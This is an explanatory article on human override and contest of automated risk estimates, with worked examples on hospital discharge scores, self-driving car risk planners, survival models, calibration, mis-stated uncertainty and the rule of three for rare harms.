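# Human Override and Contestability of Automated Risk Assessments

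## What it means to override or contest a machine's risk estimate

Automated risk assessment is the use of software to estimate how likely a harm is, how severe it would be, or both. Hospitals use these estimates to identify patients who may deteriorate, insurers to decide how much care to pay for, courts to judge who might reoffend, and self-driving cars to decide when to brake. Some estimates are wrong, and people can respond in two ways. An *override* is a decision by an authorised human to act against the machine's estimate or recommendation. A *contest* is a challenge, by or for the person affected, that can lead to the decision being reviewed and changed.

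In an invented case, hospital software gives a 79-year-old man a 3.4% chance of dying or being readmitted as an emergency within thirty days of going home. The hospital's rule is to discharge patients below 5%. The ward doctor notices that he has been confused since lunch, but nobody has yet entered this in the record the software uses. She can keep him in hospital, which makes her the *operator*, the person with authority to override. If she accepts the estimate and it is wrong, he suffers the consequences. He is the *affected person*, whose safety, care, liberty or benefits depend on the estimate. One person can be both, as when a driver supervises a partly automated car, but the passengers and pedestrians are also affected and cannot override it.

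American surgeons use a real tool with a similar division of roles. According to the American College of Surgeons (ACS) *Risk Calculator Frequently Asked Questions*, the surgeon enters 20 facts about a patient, and a statistical model built from over 4.3 million operations estimates the risk of 18 complications within thirty days. A surgeon who knows of a serious risk factor outside those 20 can press a button marked "Surgeon Adjustment of Risk", which raises every predicted risk by one or two standard deviations (a measure of spread). The button cannot lower the risks, although ACS warns in the calculator's disclaimer that missing factors may increase or decrease them. ACS also states there that it is not responsible for medical decisions that rely on the figures.

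### The chain from data to contest

Several steps separate the first piece of data from the last appeal, and different people control them. The steps in the discharge case are as follows.

| Step | In the example | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Age, diagnoses, blood results, earlier admissions | The developer picks the training records; ward staff enter the patient's own |
| Estimate | 3.4% | The developer, often an outside firm |
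| Action threshold | 5% | Hospital management |
| Action | Discharge | The software, if it books the discharge itself; otherwise staff |
| Override | The doctor keeps him in | The operator, within limits her employer sets |
| Contest | His daughter demands a review | The patient's side starts it; a reviewer decides |

The *action threshold* is the level of risk at which the system, or the person using it, does something different. Choosing it means weighing the harms of acting against the harms of not acting. Lowering it from 5% to 3% would keep this man in hospital without changing his estimate, but it would also fill beds with people who would have been fine at home. Management usually sets the threshold, though in shared medical decisions the patient can. Some men would accept a prostate biopsy at a 5% risk of cancer, others only at 20%.

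Mistakes can enter at any of these steps. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey et al., 2024), a set of recommendations on government systems, lists inaccurate, biased or irrelevant training data, automated rules that misstate the law or policy, gaps in the person's record, and humans who misread an unclear recommendation. It adds that a probabilistic tool produces some errors even when everyone uses and builds it properly. These errors are hard to contest because the affected person may have received a bad decision without anyone being at fault. Challenging only the estimate can also leave other mistakes uncorrected. If the hospital has set its 5% threshold in the wrong place, even a perfect estimate won't help the patient, and neither the doctor nor the software firm can change the threshold.

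### Precision, accuracy and calibration

Precision is how finely a number is stated. One insurer's software forecast a nursing-home stay of 16.6 days, which is precise to a tenth of a day, or 2.4 hours. Accuracy is how close the number is to the truth, and anyone can check the accuracy of this kind of forecast by counting the days the patient stayed.

Probabilities are harder to contest. The man in the example will either come to harm within thirty days or not, and an estimate of 3.4% is compatible with both outcomes. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a doctor might explain a five-year risk of death of 0.3 by saying that the model predicts 30 deaths among 100 people with the same characteristics, but nobody knows whether this patient will be one of the 30. Likewise, the estimate for the man in the example describes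 a group of people who share his recorded features. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* (2026) states that such models work from measured associations and do not estimate anyone's true individual risk.

So risk estimates have to be checked over groups. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Under the practical standard in Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues' *Calibration* (2019), 10 in every 100 patients with an estimated risk of 10% have or develop the condition.

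Suppose hospital software forecasts the risk of a bad outcome for ten patients as 1.9%, 2.4%, 2.8%, 3.0%, 3.1%, 3.4%, 3.7%, 4.2%, 4.6% and 4.9%. These add up to 34%, so if they are right, the hospital should expect about a third of one bad outcome among the ten patients. Now suppose four of them come to harm. If the forecasts were right and the cases independent, four or more bad outcomes would occur in fewer than one in 4,000 such groups. The forecasts are therefore useless as estimates of risk, even though each is given to a decimal place. But if the four patients who came to harm had the four highest forecasts, the software ranked the patients perfectly while understating the danger more than tenfold. Statisticians call this ability to rank discrimination. The hospital could still use the forecasts to decide whom to see first, but if it discharged everyone below 5%, it would have sent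 all ten patients home.

If none of the ten patients comes to harm, that doesn't prove the estimates are calibrated, because the same result would occur about one time in three even if every patient's true risk were three times the stated figure. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve.

A doctor can also improve on a well-calibrated estimate. If 3.4% of all discharged patients come to harm, software that gives every patient a risk of 3.4% is perfectly calibrated on average but does not distinguish a confused man from a lucid one. Van Calster and colleagues describe a stricter standard, which they call utopian, under which the estimate matches the observed rate for every combination of the model's inputs. Even a model that met this standard would be calibrated only for the inputs it has, which do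 not include the man's confusion.

A small difference in a risk estimate can change a decision. Riley and colleagues describe a man who would choose a biopsy if his cancer risk were 5% or more. The model's fitted equation gives him a risk of 5.1%, but averaging over uncertainty about the equation itself gives 4.7%, which reverses the advice. They want models to come with an interval showing how much an estimate might have differed if the developers had drawn a different sample of the same size. For one hypothetical brain-injury patient with a 59% risk of death or severe disability, the interval runs from 47.7% to 69.3%. How much a wide interval matters depends on where the decision threshold lies. Doctors typically consider statins at a ten-year cardiovascular risk of 10%, and *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* (2025) points out that an interval from 30% to 95%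 may then be acceptable, because the decision is the same throughout, whereas one from 5% to 30% may not be.

### Systems that act, ask or advise

A self-driving car that brakes on its own estimate acts without human input, one that stops and calls a remote assistant requests that input, and a reoffending score in a judge's file only advises. The American Medical Association (AMA) makes finer distinctions for medical software in *CPT Appendix S*, a taxonomy that guides the wording of its procedure codes. Its editorial panel revised the taxonomy in May 2026. Level III software, the highest level, starts a treatment or other measure and continues unless a doctor intervenes. Level II software must allow a reasonable opportunity to stop an impending action, for instance through an alert. Level I software makes recommendations that a doctor accepts or rejects. Below these levels are programs that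 supply a risk score without a conclusion, and programs that supply relevant data without a score.

A practical way to sort such systems is by what happens if the human does nothing. At Level I, nothing happens. At Levels II and III, the action goes ahead, so a doctor who is busy or unaware has in effect agreed to it.

Systems that request human review refer only the cases they were designed to flag, usually those with high computed uncertainty. A *confident error*, a wrong estimate that the system reports with high certainty, triggers no request. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that even a system that detects high uncertainty may not hand over control if nobody has built a mechanism for it.

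An advisory score can settle the outcome even when a person formally decides. By the time the operator sees the score, the software has selected which facts count and combined them. Operators may follow the output because a computer produced it, a tendency known as automation bias, or because they doubt their own expertise or fear the consequences of rejecting a recommendation that later proves right. Workload also matters, as does the order of the queue, since an operator cannot correct a low score on a case she never sees. The EDPS calls human decisions made under the influence of a system's recommendations "quasi-automation", and proposes that where operators rely heavily on the output, the organisation should presume automation and supervise the system as if it acted alone.

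*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) notes that the right to contest in Article 22(3) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, covers decisions based solely on automated processing. On that strict reading, even a human's simple approval of the score can remove the affected person's right to challenge it, which seems perverse because human review is meant to be a safeguard.

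### How override and contest differ

An override happens before the action or during it. EDPS calls this period the critical window, when an operator can still step in before the output takes effect. The window may last a second or two in a car and perhaps an afternoon on a hospital ward. In EDPS's account, the operator has proper training and enough authority to override. It adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research: a means of intervening, the information needed to judge the output, real freedom to depart from it, and intentions that fit the role. A stop button provides only the means of intervening. The doctor on the ward also needs to know what the 3.4% estimate leaves out, and she needs a manager who will not hold it against her when she keeps patients in their beds.

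The person affected by a decision is the one who contests it, usually afterwards and over days or months. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) defines contestability as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. It separates this from recourse, which is advice on how to get a better result next time, and from justifying the model as a whole, which is work for experts. Telling a rejected applicant to get another internship is recourse and assumes the rejection was sound, whereas an applicant who contests the rejection assumes it was not. The organisation that made the decision may have reasons to hide its error.

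Huang and Grote distinguish evidence sufficient to trigger a review of a decision from evidence sufficient to overturn it, and they require only the first for contestability. That lower bar seems right for a challenger who has never seen the model, such as a patient's daughter, because requiring proof at the outset would make her do the reviewer's job.

Contesting a risk estimate must lead to a real review. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) describes contestation as "a credible second look" that includes impartial reconsideration on defined timelines, an explanation and a remedy. Landau and colleagues call notice an essential prerequisite because people must know there is something to challenge. They also list ordinary obstacles: the cost of a lawyer, confusing paperwork, and hours away from work or from someone who needs care.

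An override can itself be contested. A doctor might make a harmful override by sending home a patient whom the software had marked as high-risk, in which case the family would contest her decision. Huang and Grote limit their account to fully automated decisions for simplicity, but they explain that a person who uses an estimate to make a decision can misuse a good one or make up for a bad one, so the challenger has to reconstruct both the model's output and what the person did with it.

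The use of "override" and "contest" varies between fields. The OECD (2024) addresses them under separate headings in its AI Principles, which state that people who suffer adverse effects should have the information to challenge an output, and that there should be mechanisms to override a system that risks undue harm. An earlier version of the AMA taxonomy used "override" for a doctor's act at Level II and "contest" for one at Level III. Both are overrides by the definitions above, because the doctor performs them, not the patient.

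### Which harms a later appeal can undo

An agency that wrongly cuts a benefit can repair the harm by paying the arrears. An insurer can reimburse a bill, and a court can order the correction of a false entry in a file. Death and permanent injury cannot be undone, nor can missing a treatment that would have worked only in the first weeks. Many other harms can be only partly repaired. A judge can release a wrongly detained man, but cannot give him back the month he lost, or necessarily the job he lost during it. Delay can also make a repairable harm irreparable. An agency might be able to fully repair a benefit cut in March, but by June the family may have lost its home.

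Under Article 7(2)(i) of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced on the compliance site myctrl.tools, outcomes with an adverse impact on health, safety or fundamental rights do not count as easily reversible. EDPS quotes the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, who argues that where public bodies use algorithms at large scale and the damage may be irreversible, remedies after the fact are insufficient by themselves and protection must also come before use. EDPS gives the example of a system that selects people for arrest and search. Officers may release a suspect after a human reviews the case, but the search has already taken place.

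A right of appeal cannot make up for a missing override when the harm is quick and irreversible. In those cases, the operator must prevent the harm, or the people who set the threshold and decide whether to use the system must do so earlier. When the harm is slower, an institution can postpone the action until the review ends, for example by continuing to pay for care during an appeal. Even a challenge that comes too late to prevent the harm can win compensation, and it may expose a fault before it affects others.

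### What each kind of evidence can show

Working through a score's arithmetic shows how inputs and modelling choices change the number. Tests and audits compare many estimates with outcomes, which can reveal poor calibration but not how a doctor or judge uses the score. Decision theory provides a standard for judging that use by specifying when an override should improve the result, given assumptions about what the operator knows and how harmful each mistake would be.

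Experiments can check whether people override in the right cases because the researchers know the correct answer in advance, but participants often have little at stake. Field records cover real decisions, but they show only the outcome of the choice that was made. If a doctor keeps a patient in hospital, nobody learns how the patient would have fared at home, a problem researchers call *selective labels*. Accident investigators can reconstruct one failure in detail, but a single crash can't show how often such failures happen, and investigators seldom study the overrides that prevented a crash.

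Appeal records give an *overturn rate*, the share of appealed decisions that reviewers reverse. This rate excludes people who never appealed, who may have had weaker cases or less time and money. Designs for contestable systems describe what an institution could offer, and laws set out what a person may demand, but records of practice are needed to show what people receive.

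## How machines calculate harm and survival, and where the calculation can mislead

A self-driving car's software predicts where everyone nearby will be over the next few seconds and calculates how bad a collision would be. A hospital's survival model instead estimates a patient's chances from the records of earlier patients, without a physical model of the patient. Both produce a single number, and an error at any stage can change that number without leaving a visible trace.

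### A vehicle planner, step by step

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a planner with published code, so outsiders can follow the whole calculation. The planner generates many candidate paths for the car, each a series of planned positions. For every path, it calculates a risk value for each nearby road user. It then selects one path, follows it for one time step and starts again.

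A neural network first predicts where other road users will go. For every future moment, it produces a bivariate normal distribution, a two-dimensional bell curve centered on the most likely position. A standard deviation in each direction describes how widely the probability spreads. For each planned position of the car, the software then calculates the probability that the car would collide with another road user, such as a cyclist, given the shapes of both.

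The planner scores harm from 0, for a collision that hurts nobody, to 1, for the greatest possible harm. It first calculates how much the collision would change each party's velocity, which depends on their masses, their speeds and the angle between them. The lighter party always undergoes the larger change. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian, the calculated change is about 9.5 m/s for the pedestrian and 0.5 m/s for the car. An S-shaped function then converts this change and the area of impact into a value between 0 and 1. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted that function to American crash records, measuring harm as the probability of a serious injury or worse, with separate versions for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists.

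By design, the harm calculation leaves out age and sex, to comply with the recommendations of ethics committees, and does not rank death against a lifelong disability. A frail 85-year-old and a healthy 25-year-old therefore get the same harm value for the same impact. Ignoring these differences may be the right policy, but it makes the harm value less accurate for both people.

Risk is the collision probability multiplied by the harm. In an invented case, a path takes the car past a cyclist, and the planner calculates three values:

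| Time from now | Collision probability | Harm | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.1% | 0.3 | 0.0003 |
| 2 seconds | 0.4% | 0.5 | 0.0020 |
| 3 seconds | 0.2% | 0.6 | 0.0012 |

The planner takes the maximum, 0.0020, as the cyclist's risk for the whole path. Adding the three values could count the same crash more than once, because a car on course to hit the cyclist after two seconds may still overlap with him after three. But taking the maximum can understate the risk. The chance of a collision at some point on this path is between 0.4%, the highest single value, and 0.7%, the sum, and the planner uses the lower figure. It also gives the same risk to a path with one dangerous moment and a path that stays equally dangerous throughout.

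The planner assumes that collisions with different road users are independent and combines their risks by multiplying the chances of avoiding each one. It does this only for the risk to the car itself, when checking a path against the maximum acceptable risk. If the car's own risk were 0.002 from one road user and 0.001 from another, the combined risk would be just under 0.003.

The planner chooses among the acceptable paths by scoring each one on risk, comfort and progress. The risk score combines the average risk across all road users, the differences between their risks, and the worst harm anyone could suffer regardless of its probability. It gives less weight to the risk faced by road users who are responsible for the danger, such as someone breaking a traffic rule. The weights on these factors are value judgements. Geisslinger and colleagues set them equal for their tests and left the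 real values to public agreement.

The paper compares the planner with a "selfish" version that minimised only the car's own risk, using 2,000 simulated scenarios. Among the 100 highest risk values for each group, the calculated risks to pedestrians and cyclists were much lower with the planner, while the risks to the car were similar. However, the harm to pedestrians and cyclists in the simulated accidents was about the same with both versions. The paper attributes this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents. The claim that the planner protects pedestrians therefore has stronger support from its own risk figures than from the simulated accidents.

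The paper also acknowledges that the planner models only uncertainty about what other road users will do next. It leaves out errors in detecting or locating them and in controlling the car. If the sensors miss a pedestrian, the planner predicts no path for her and omits her from the risk it calculates for each route.

### How the vehicles collide, and whose risk counts

*Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as expected severity, which is the average severity over all the positions, headings and speeds the other vehicle might have, weighted by their probabilities. The method represents each vehicle as overlapping circles for its front, middle and rear, and uses a separate severity function for each pair of circles. In a simulation of one car striking another from the side at 50 km/h, the peak risk was 121,000 for a hit on the driver's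 door, 107,000 near the front and 69,000 near the rear. These figures are weighted energies, so they are not comparable with a harm value between 0 and 1.

The weights account for much of that pattern. Tolksdorf and colleagues set them by hand, giving a front-to-side impact a weight of 20, a front-to-front impact 5 and everything else 1. Their severity formula is also open to question. In two of their test cases, one car travels at 15 m/s and the other at 5 m/s, so they close at 20 m/s head-on and at 10 m/s when the faster car hits the slower one from behind. In standard mechanics, the energy available to do damage depends on the square of the closing speed, so the head-on crash has four times as much. The formula instead adds the squares of the two speeds for a head-on crash and subtracts them for a rear-end one, so before weighting the head-on crash has only 1.25 times as much. Geisslinger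 and colleagues' formula uses the closing speed. Two published methods can therefore disagree widely about how much worse one crash is than another, and a passenger who saw only the final risk could not tell which method produced it.

The circles extend slightly beyond the vehicles' outlines, so this simplification can only raise the calculated collision probability. The result can still be too low if the bell curves are wrong, or if the errors in position, heading and speed are related, because the method assumes they are independent.

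Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, argue that the same encounter on the road poses a different risk to each person involved. When a driverless car overtakes through another driver's blind spot, it may detect that driver's exact position while he has no idea the car is there. A collision may also injure one side much more than the other. Their planner therefore estimates the risk from both the car's perspective and the other road user's, and can minimise the average of the two.

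The researchers tested this in 683 simulated scenarios. Compared with a car that minimised only its own risk, the car that minimised the average risk took on 7.5% to 8.7% more risk, while the risk to each of the other road users fell by 8.4% to 22.3%. These percentages depend on a guess about the uncertainty in how other people predict a driverless car's behaviour. Hardly any models of those predictions exist, so the researchers set the uncertainty by hand at low, moderate or high. The simulated road users also never reacted to the car.

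Tolksdorf and colleagues criticise Geisslinger's planner for ignoring differences in both uncertainty and severity. They are right about uncertainty, since the 2022 planner uses only the car's own predictions. Their criticism about severity seems too strong, because the 2022 harm formula already assigns the pedestrian a much larger change in velocity than the car that hits her.

### From past patients to one patient's chances

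A survival model begins with follow-up time. For each past patient, researchers record when follow-up began, for example at discharge, and how long they could observe the patient. Some patients die during that time. Others are still alive when the study closes, or move away and lose contact with the hospital. Statisticians call the records of this second group censored, because researchers know only that these patients survived at least until the date they were last observed.

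The Kaplan–Meier method uses each censored record up to the point where it ends. A hypothetical one-year study of ten patients shows how the method works.

| Month | What happens | Patients under observation just before | Estimated survival so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | One dies | 10 | 9/10 = 90% |
| 3 | One moves away | 9 | 90% |
| 5 | One dies | 8 | 90% × 7/8 = 78.8% |
| 6 | One stops attending | 7 | 78.8% |
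| 9 | One dies | 6 | 78.8% × 5/6 = 65.6% |
| 12 | The study closes | 5 | 65.6% |

At each death, the method multiplies the survival rate so far by the share of patients under observation who were still alive afterward. Simpler methods give different answers. Counting the two missing patients as survivors would give a one-year survival rate of 70%, and leaving them out would give 62.5%.

The 65.6% estimate is correct only if the missing patients had the same prospects as those who stayed. The patient who stopped attending in month six may have recovered, or he may have been too ill to travel. If people tend to stop attending shortly before they die, the model will overestimate survival, and a larger study with the same problem will still overestimate it, but with a narrower confidence interval.

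To estimate an individual's risk from group data, many models use a method that the statistician David Cox published in 1972. It starts from a survival curve for a reference patient and multiplies that patient's death rate according to the individual's characteristics. If kidney disease doubles the death rate and ten more years of age multiply it by 1.5, a patient with kidney disease who is ten years older than the reference patient has three times the reference rate. If the reference patient has a 90% chance of surviving a year, the older patient's chance is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%, and the risk of death is 27.1%.

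The model can make an estimate even if nobody in the records had this exact combination. It assumes that the two effects multiply and that each stays constant all year. If kidney disease kills mainly in the first month after discharge, the full-year estimate might be about right while the first-month estimate is far too low.

Every such estimate also needs a horizon, a date when counting stops. With a thirty-day horizon, a patient who dies on day 31 counts as a success. The UK's liver allocation score counts survival over five years. If a transplant would give one patient forty more years and another six, the score treats both as gaining at most five.

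A risk estimate also depends on which event the model predicts. A patient who dies at home cannot be readmitted, so a model that predicts only readmission can make a dangerous discharge look like a good one. Counting death and readmission together, as the 3.4% estimate for the 79-year-old man does, avoids this. But his doctor can't tell from the combined figure how much of the risk is death and how much is readmission.

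### What happens when the spread is wrong

Small errors in a standard deviation can produce large errors in the calculated risk. Suppose a planner predicts a gap of 3 metres between the car and a cyclist, with a standard deviation of 0.75 metres. A collision would occur only if the planner had overestimated the gap by at least 3 metres, or four standard deviations. If the errors follow a bell curve, the probability of this is about 0.003%, or one in 32,000.

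If the true standard deviation is 1.5 metres, the same gap is only two standard deviations, and the probability is about 2.3%, or one in 44. Because the planner's estimate of the spread was half the true value, it understated the risk by a factor of about 700, even if its estimate of the cyclist's position was exactly right. Reporting the risk as 0.00317% would make it look more exact without correcting the error.

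The neural network that predicts the position usually predicts the standard deviation too. *Collaborative Trajectory Prediction via Late Fusion* (2026) describes how such a network learns to do this. During training, each prediction receives a penalty with two parts. One part grows with the predicted standard deviation, which discourages vague predictions. The other divides the squared error by the square of the standard deviation, which penalizes a large error heavily if the predicted standard deviation was small. In theory, the penalty is lowest when the predicted standard deviation matches the typical error.

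Training does not reliably make a network's predicted uncertainty match its actual errors. Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026), in *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*, tested networks on recordings of real pedestrians. If a two-dimensional bell curve is right, about 99% of people should end up within three standard deviations of the predicted position. For one network trained in the usual way, only about 82% did at a site called ETH, so about 18% fell outside that region instead of 1%. The network had fitted the small number of ETH recordings too closely. At another site, the same type of network predicted too wide a spread, and its one-standard-deviation regions held about 67% of positions instead of 39%.

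In *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026) tested how a simulated robot moves through a corridor full of pedestrians when its stated uncertainty is wrong. When they made the stated uncertainty too small, the robot's average predicted collision risk in the most crowded scene was 0.09%, yet it was within collision distance of a person in 4.8% of time steps. The robot exceeded its risk limit even though its predicted risk stayed within it. Because the researchers introduced this overconfidence deliberately, the experiment cannot show how common it is in real robots. But the predicted risk was also too low when they made the stated uncertainty too large.

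Adding extra uncertainty for safety can lower the calculated risk. In the cyclist example, a wider spread raises the risk because the predicted position is outside the danger zone. But if the predicted position is in the middle of a danger zone one metre wide, a wider spread lowers the risk because it moves probability outside the zone. The calculated chance of a hit is 95% with a standard deviation of 0.25 metres, 38% with one metre, and 8% with five metres.

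Greater uncertainty can lower the calculated risk, an effect that Serfling and colleagues call probability dilution and observed in the crowded corridor. When they inflated the uncertainty about the pedestrians but kept the robot overconfident about its own position, it reached its goal in 95% of runs. When they also inflated the uncertainty about the robot's position, the average predicted risk fell from 1.59% to 0.76%, the robot sped up, and it reached its goal in only 67% of runs.

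### Why an estimate can be confident and wrong

Confident errors can come from a misjudged spread, the choice of data, the outcome the developer measures, or the way the software presents its result.

An estimate can mislead when it relies on the wrong comparison group. A surgical model might draw on 50,000 operations, of which only 40 involved patients under thirty. Its estimate for a 28-year-old can still come with a narrow interval, because the model extends the trend it found among people in their sixties and seventies. Someone who sees only the total can't tell how few of the cases resemble hers. The group can also be too broad, as in the discharge example, where the man's 3.4% figure covers both confused and lucid patients.

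Developers often cannot measure the outcome they care about, so they train the model on a proxy that is easier to record. In *Beta Distribution Learning for Reliable Roadway Crash Risk Assessment*, Elallaf, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) describe a model that estimates the risk of fatal crashes from satellite images of Texas. They wanted to know how dangerous each location is, but they only had records of where people had died. In training, they labelled every location without a recorded fatal crash as having almost no risk, with high certainty. Yet fatal crashes are so rare that most dangerous places will have none in a given period. A blind bend where nobody has died yet gets the same label as a straight, empty road, so the model is trained to predict almost no risk, with high certainty, for both.

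A risk model can underestimate a danger that past treatment has reduced. In the 1990s, American researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. Rich Caruana and colleagues explained in 2015 that the pattern in the records was real. Doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous and often sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. The model's estimate for asthma patients therefore reflected the effect of intensive care, and a hospital that used it to decide whom to send home would have applied it to patients who received no such care.

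Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the error, because asthma patients there did survive more often. Recognizing it required knowing how doctors treated these patients. The researchers found the rule because that model was readable. They worried that their more accurate neural network might contain similar patterns that nobody could see, so they decided against using it on patients.

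A model's confidence is based on the cases it learned from and may not carry over to cases that differ from them, a problem known as distribution shift. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues trained a pedestrian predictor on three sites and tested it on a fourth, using each of the four sites as the test site in turn. The stated share of pedestrians inside its predicted regions differed from the actual share by an average of 19.6 percentage points, compared with 10.9 points when they trained and tested it on the same site. At the ETH site, the predictor trained elsewhere had more data to learn from, and its average position error fell from 1.14 to 0.93 metres, but its calibration gap, the difference between the stated and actual shares, rose from 15.7 to 27.4 points. A developer who checked only the position error would have seen an improvement and missed that the stated shares had become less accurate.

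*Thin tails.* The bell curve makes large errors extremely rare, but real errors may not follow it. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) points out that a safety region calculated from a bell curve is exact only if the errors have that shape and the predicted spread. In the cyclist example, the bell curve could understate the risk even if the standard deviation of 0.75 metres were correct. If the errors had the same standard deviation but followed a curve with fatter tails (a rescaled Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom), the probability of a 3-metre error would be about 0.3%, nearly 100 times the bell curve's figure. Cyclists usually ride in a straight line but occasionally swerve around a pothole, and a bell curve fitted to the ordinary rides gives such a swerve almost no probability.

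One remedy is conformal prediction, which enlarges or shrinks the regions until they cover the desired share of cases that the model did not train on. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) reports that this brought coverage close to its 95% target. A 95% region still misses one case in twenty, and crashes come from those missed cases. The standard method needs only 19 test cases to set a 95% region, but more than 30,000 to set one that misses only 0.003% of cases. These test cases must also resemble the ones the car will meet later, so the method helps little against distribution shift.

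A planner can compare only the paths it has generated. If Geisslinger's planner samples gentle swerves and hard braking but no path that combines braking with a move onto the verge, it will select the best of the sampled paths, however well it has calculated their risks. Similarly, a hospital model might compare sending a patient home with keeping him on the ward, and correctly find the ward safer, when nobody has entered the option of sending him home with a nurse visiting twice a day. In both cases someone has to notice the missing option, because better data about the existing ones would not help.

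Elallaf and colleagues' road model produces a distribution of possible risks for each location but reports only the mean as the score. Two locations can both score 0.10 even if the standard deviation is 0.09 for one and 0.01 for the other. A road engineer might want to inspect the more uncertain location before deciding anything, but she can't identify it from the score. Multiplying probability by harm also loses information. A 1% chance of a harm of 0.1 and a 0.1% chance of the greatest possible harm both give a risk of 0.001. Geisslinger and colleagues therefore include a separate term for the worst harm in their risk cost, but they add it to the other terms, so the final cost of a path still doesn't show which kind of danger it contains.

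These errors can occur together. A road model trained on a proxy outcome may be used on a new kind of junction, and its interface may omit any uncertainty the model calculated.

### Rare harms and the rule of three

Some harms are so rare that a set of records contains none. That does not make the risk zero, and a simple calculation shows how high it could still be. Take n independent trials, each with the same unknown probability p of harm. The probability that none of them produces harm is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. To find the highest p that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, set that probability to 5%:

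(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So n × p ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a hospital discharges 60 patients and none comes to harm, the true rate of harm could still be about 5%, the invented hospital's discharge threshold. If a bend has had no fatal crash in thirty years, the true rate could still be one every ten years. A developer would need about 95,000 similar passes without a collision to support the planner's figure of 0.003% for the cyclist.

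The result is an upper limit. A clean record of 60 patients cannot rule out rates below about 5%, but this doesn't make a 5% rate likely, and the real one may be far lower.

A company might claim that its cars cause no more than one death per hundred million kilometres. If each kilometre counts as a trial, the rule requires three hundred million kilometres without a death. A hundred million would be much too few, because although cars that exactly met the claim would cover that distance without a death 37% of the time, cars twice as dangerous would do so 14% of the time, and cars three times as dangerous 5% of the time. Driving day and night at 50 km/h, one car would need nearly 700 years to cover three hundred million kilometres, and a fleet of a thousand would need about eight months.

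A single death raises the requirement to about 470 million kilometres, and a second raises it to 630 million. Measuring the death rate takes far more driving than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate the rate to within about 20%, the company would need to observe roughly 96 deaths, which would take 9.6 billion kilometres at one death per hundred million kilometres.

The arithmetic also assumes that every kilometre carries the same risk, but this is never quite true. Three hundred million kilometres on dry motorways would reveal little about the risk on city streets in the rain. If the company changes the software halfway through, it can count the earlier kilometres only if it can argue that the change did not make the cars more dangerous. Simulated driving can add distance easily, but it includes only the hazards that its designers put in. Crashes that cause injuries are much more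 common than deaths, so a company can measure their rate sooner. It can use that rate as a proxy outcome for deaths only if the ratio of injuries to deaths is known for cars driven by this software.

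## Tests and audits of risk scores

The usual way to check a hospital's discharge software is to sort its past risk estimates into bins and compare the average estimate in each bin with the share of those patients who came to harm. The table shows an invented example with 1,000 patients, from before the hospital began discharging everyone with an estimated risk below 5%.

| Stated risk | Patients | Average stated risk | Came to harm | Observed rate | Gap |
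|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 700 | 3% | 21 | 3% | 0 points |
| 5% to 10% | 200 | 7% | 16 | 8% | 1 point |
| Over 10% | 100 | 20% | 15 | 15% | 5 points |

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of patients in each bin. Here it is 0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 5, or 0.7 percentage points. The result depends on the choice of bins. With all 1,000 patients in one bin, the average stated risk would be 5.5%, the observed rate 5.2% and the error 0.3 points, because overestimates at the top would partly cancel underestimates in the middle. Very narrow bins inflate the error, because a bin of six patients will usually show a gap by chance.

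A low ECE can also hide inaccurate scores for a particular group. Suppose 100 of the 700 patients in the lowest bin were confused, like the 79-year-old man, and the software had no record of it. Suppose also that 15 of them came to harm, compared with 6 of the other 600. The observed rates were 15% and 1%, but the software predicted about 3% for both groups. The bin's gap is still zero because 3% of all 700 patients came to harm. An auditor can find the problem only by comparing patients with and without confusion, which requires somebody to have recorded it.

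Some auditors also use the Brier score, the average squared difference between each estimate and its outcome (1 for harm, 0 for no harm). For these 700 patients it is 0.0291, and it would fall to 0.0267 if the software's inputs included which patients were confused. But an auditor can't tell from 0.0291 alone that a better score was possible.

### Confidence when conditions change

For software that labels images, researchers calculate the expected calibration error (ECE) by comparing its confidence in its labels with how often they are right. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) did this for 16 models that classify satellite and aerial images. They trained a simple classifier on top of each model using clean images, then tested it on images with artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur, each at five levels of severity.

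On clean images the models were right 84% of the time, and their average expected calibration error (ECE) was below 4 points. Accuracy fell to 34% under the middle grade of cloud and 15% under the heaviest, but the models' confidence did not fall to match. Under the heaviest cloud the ECE ranged from 32 to 82 points, and almost every model was overconfident. Testing on clean images would not have helped a buyer avoid the worst models, because the ranking by calibration on clean images was almost unrelated to the ranking under the middle grade of cloud (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order).

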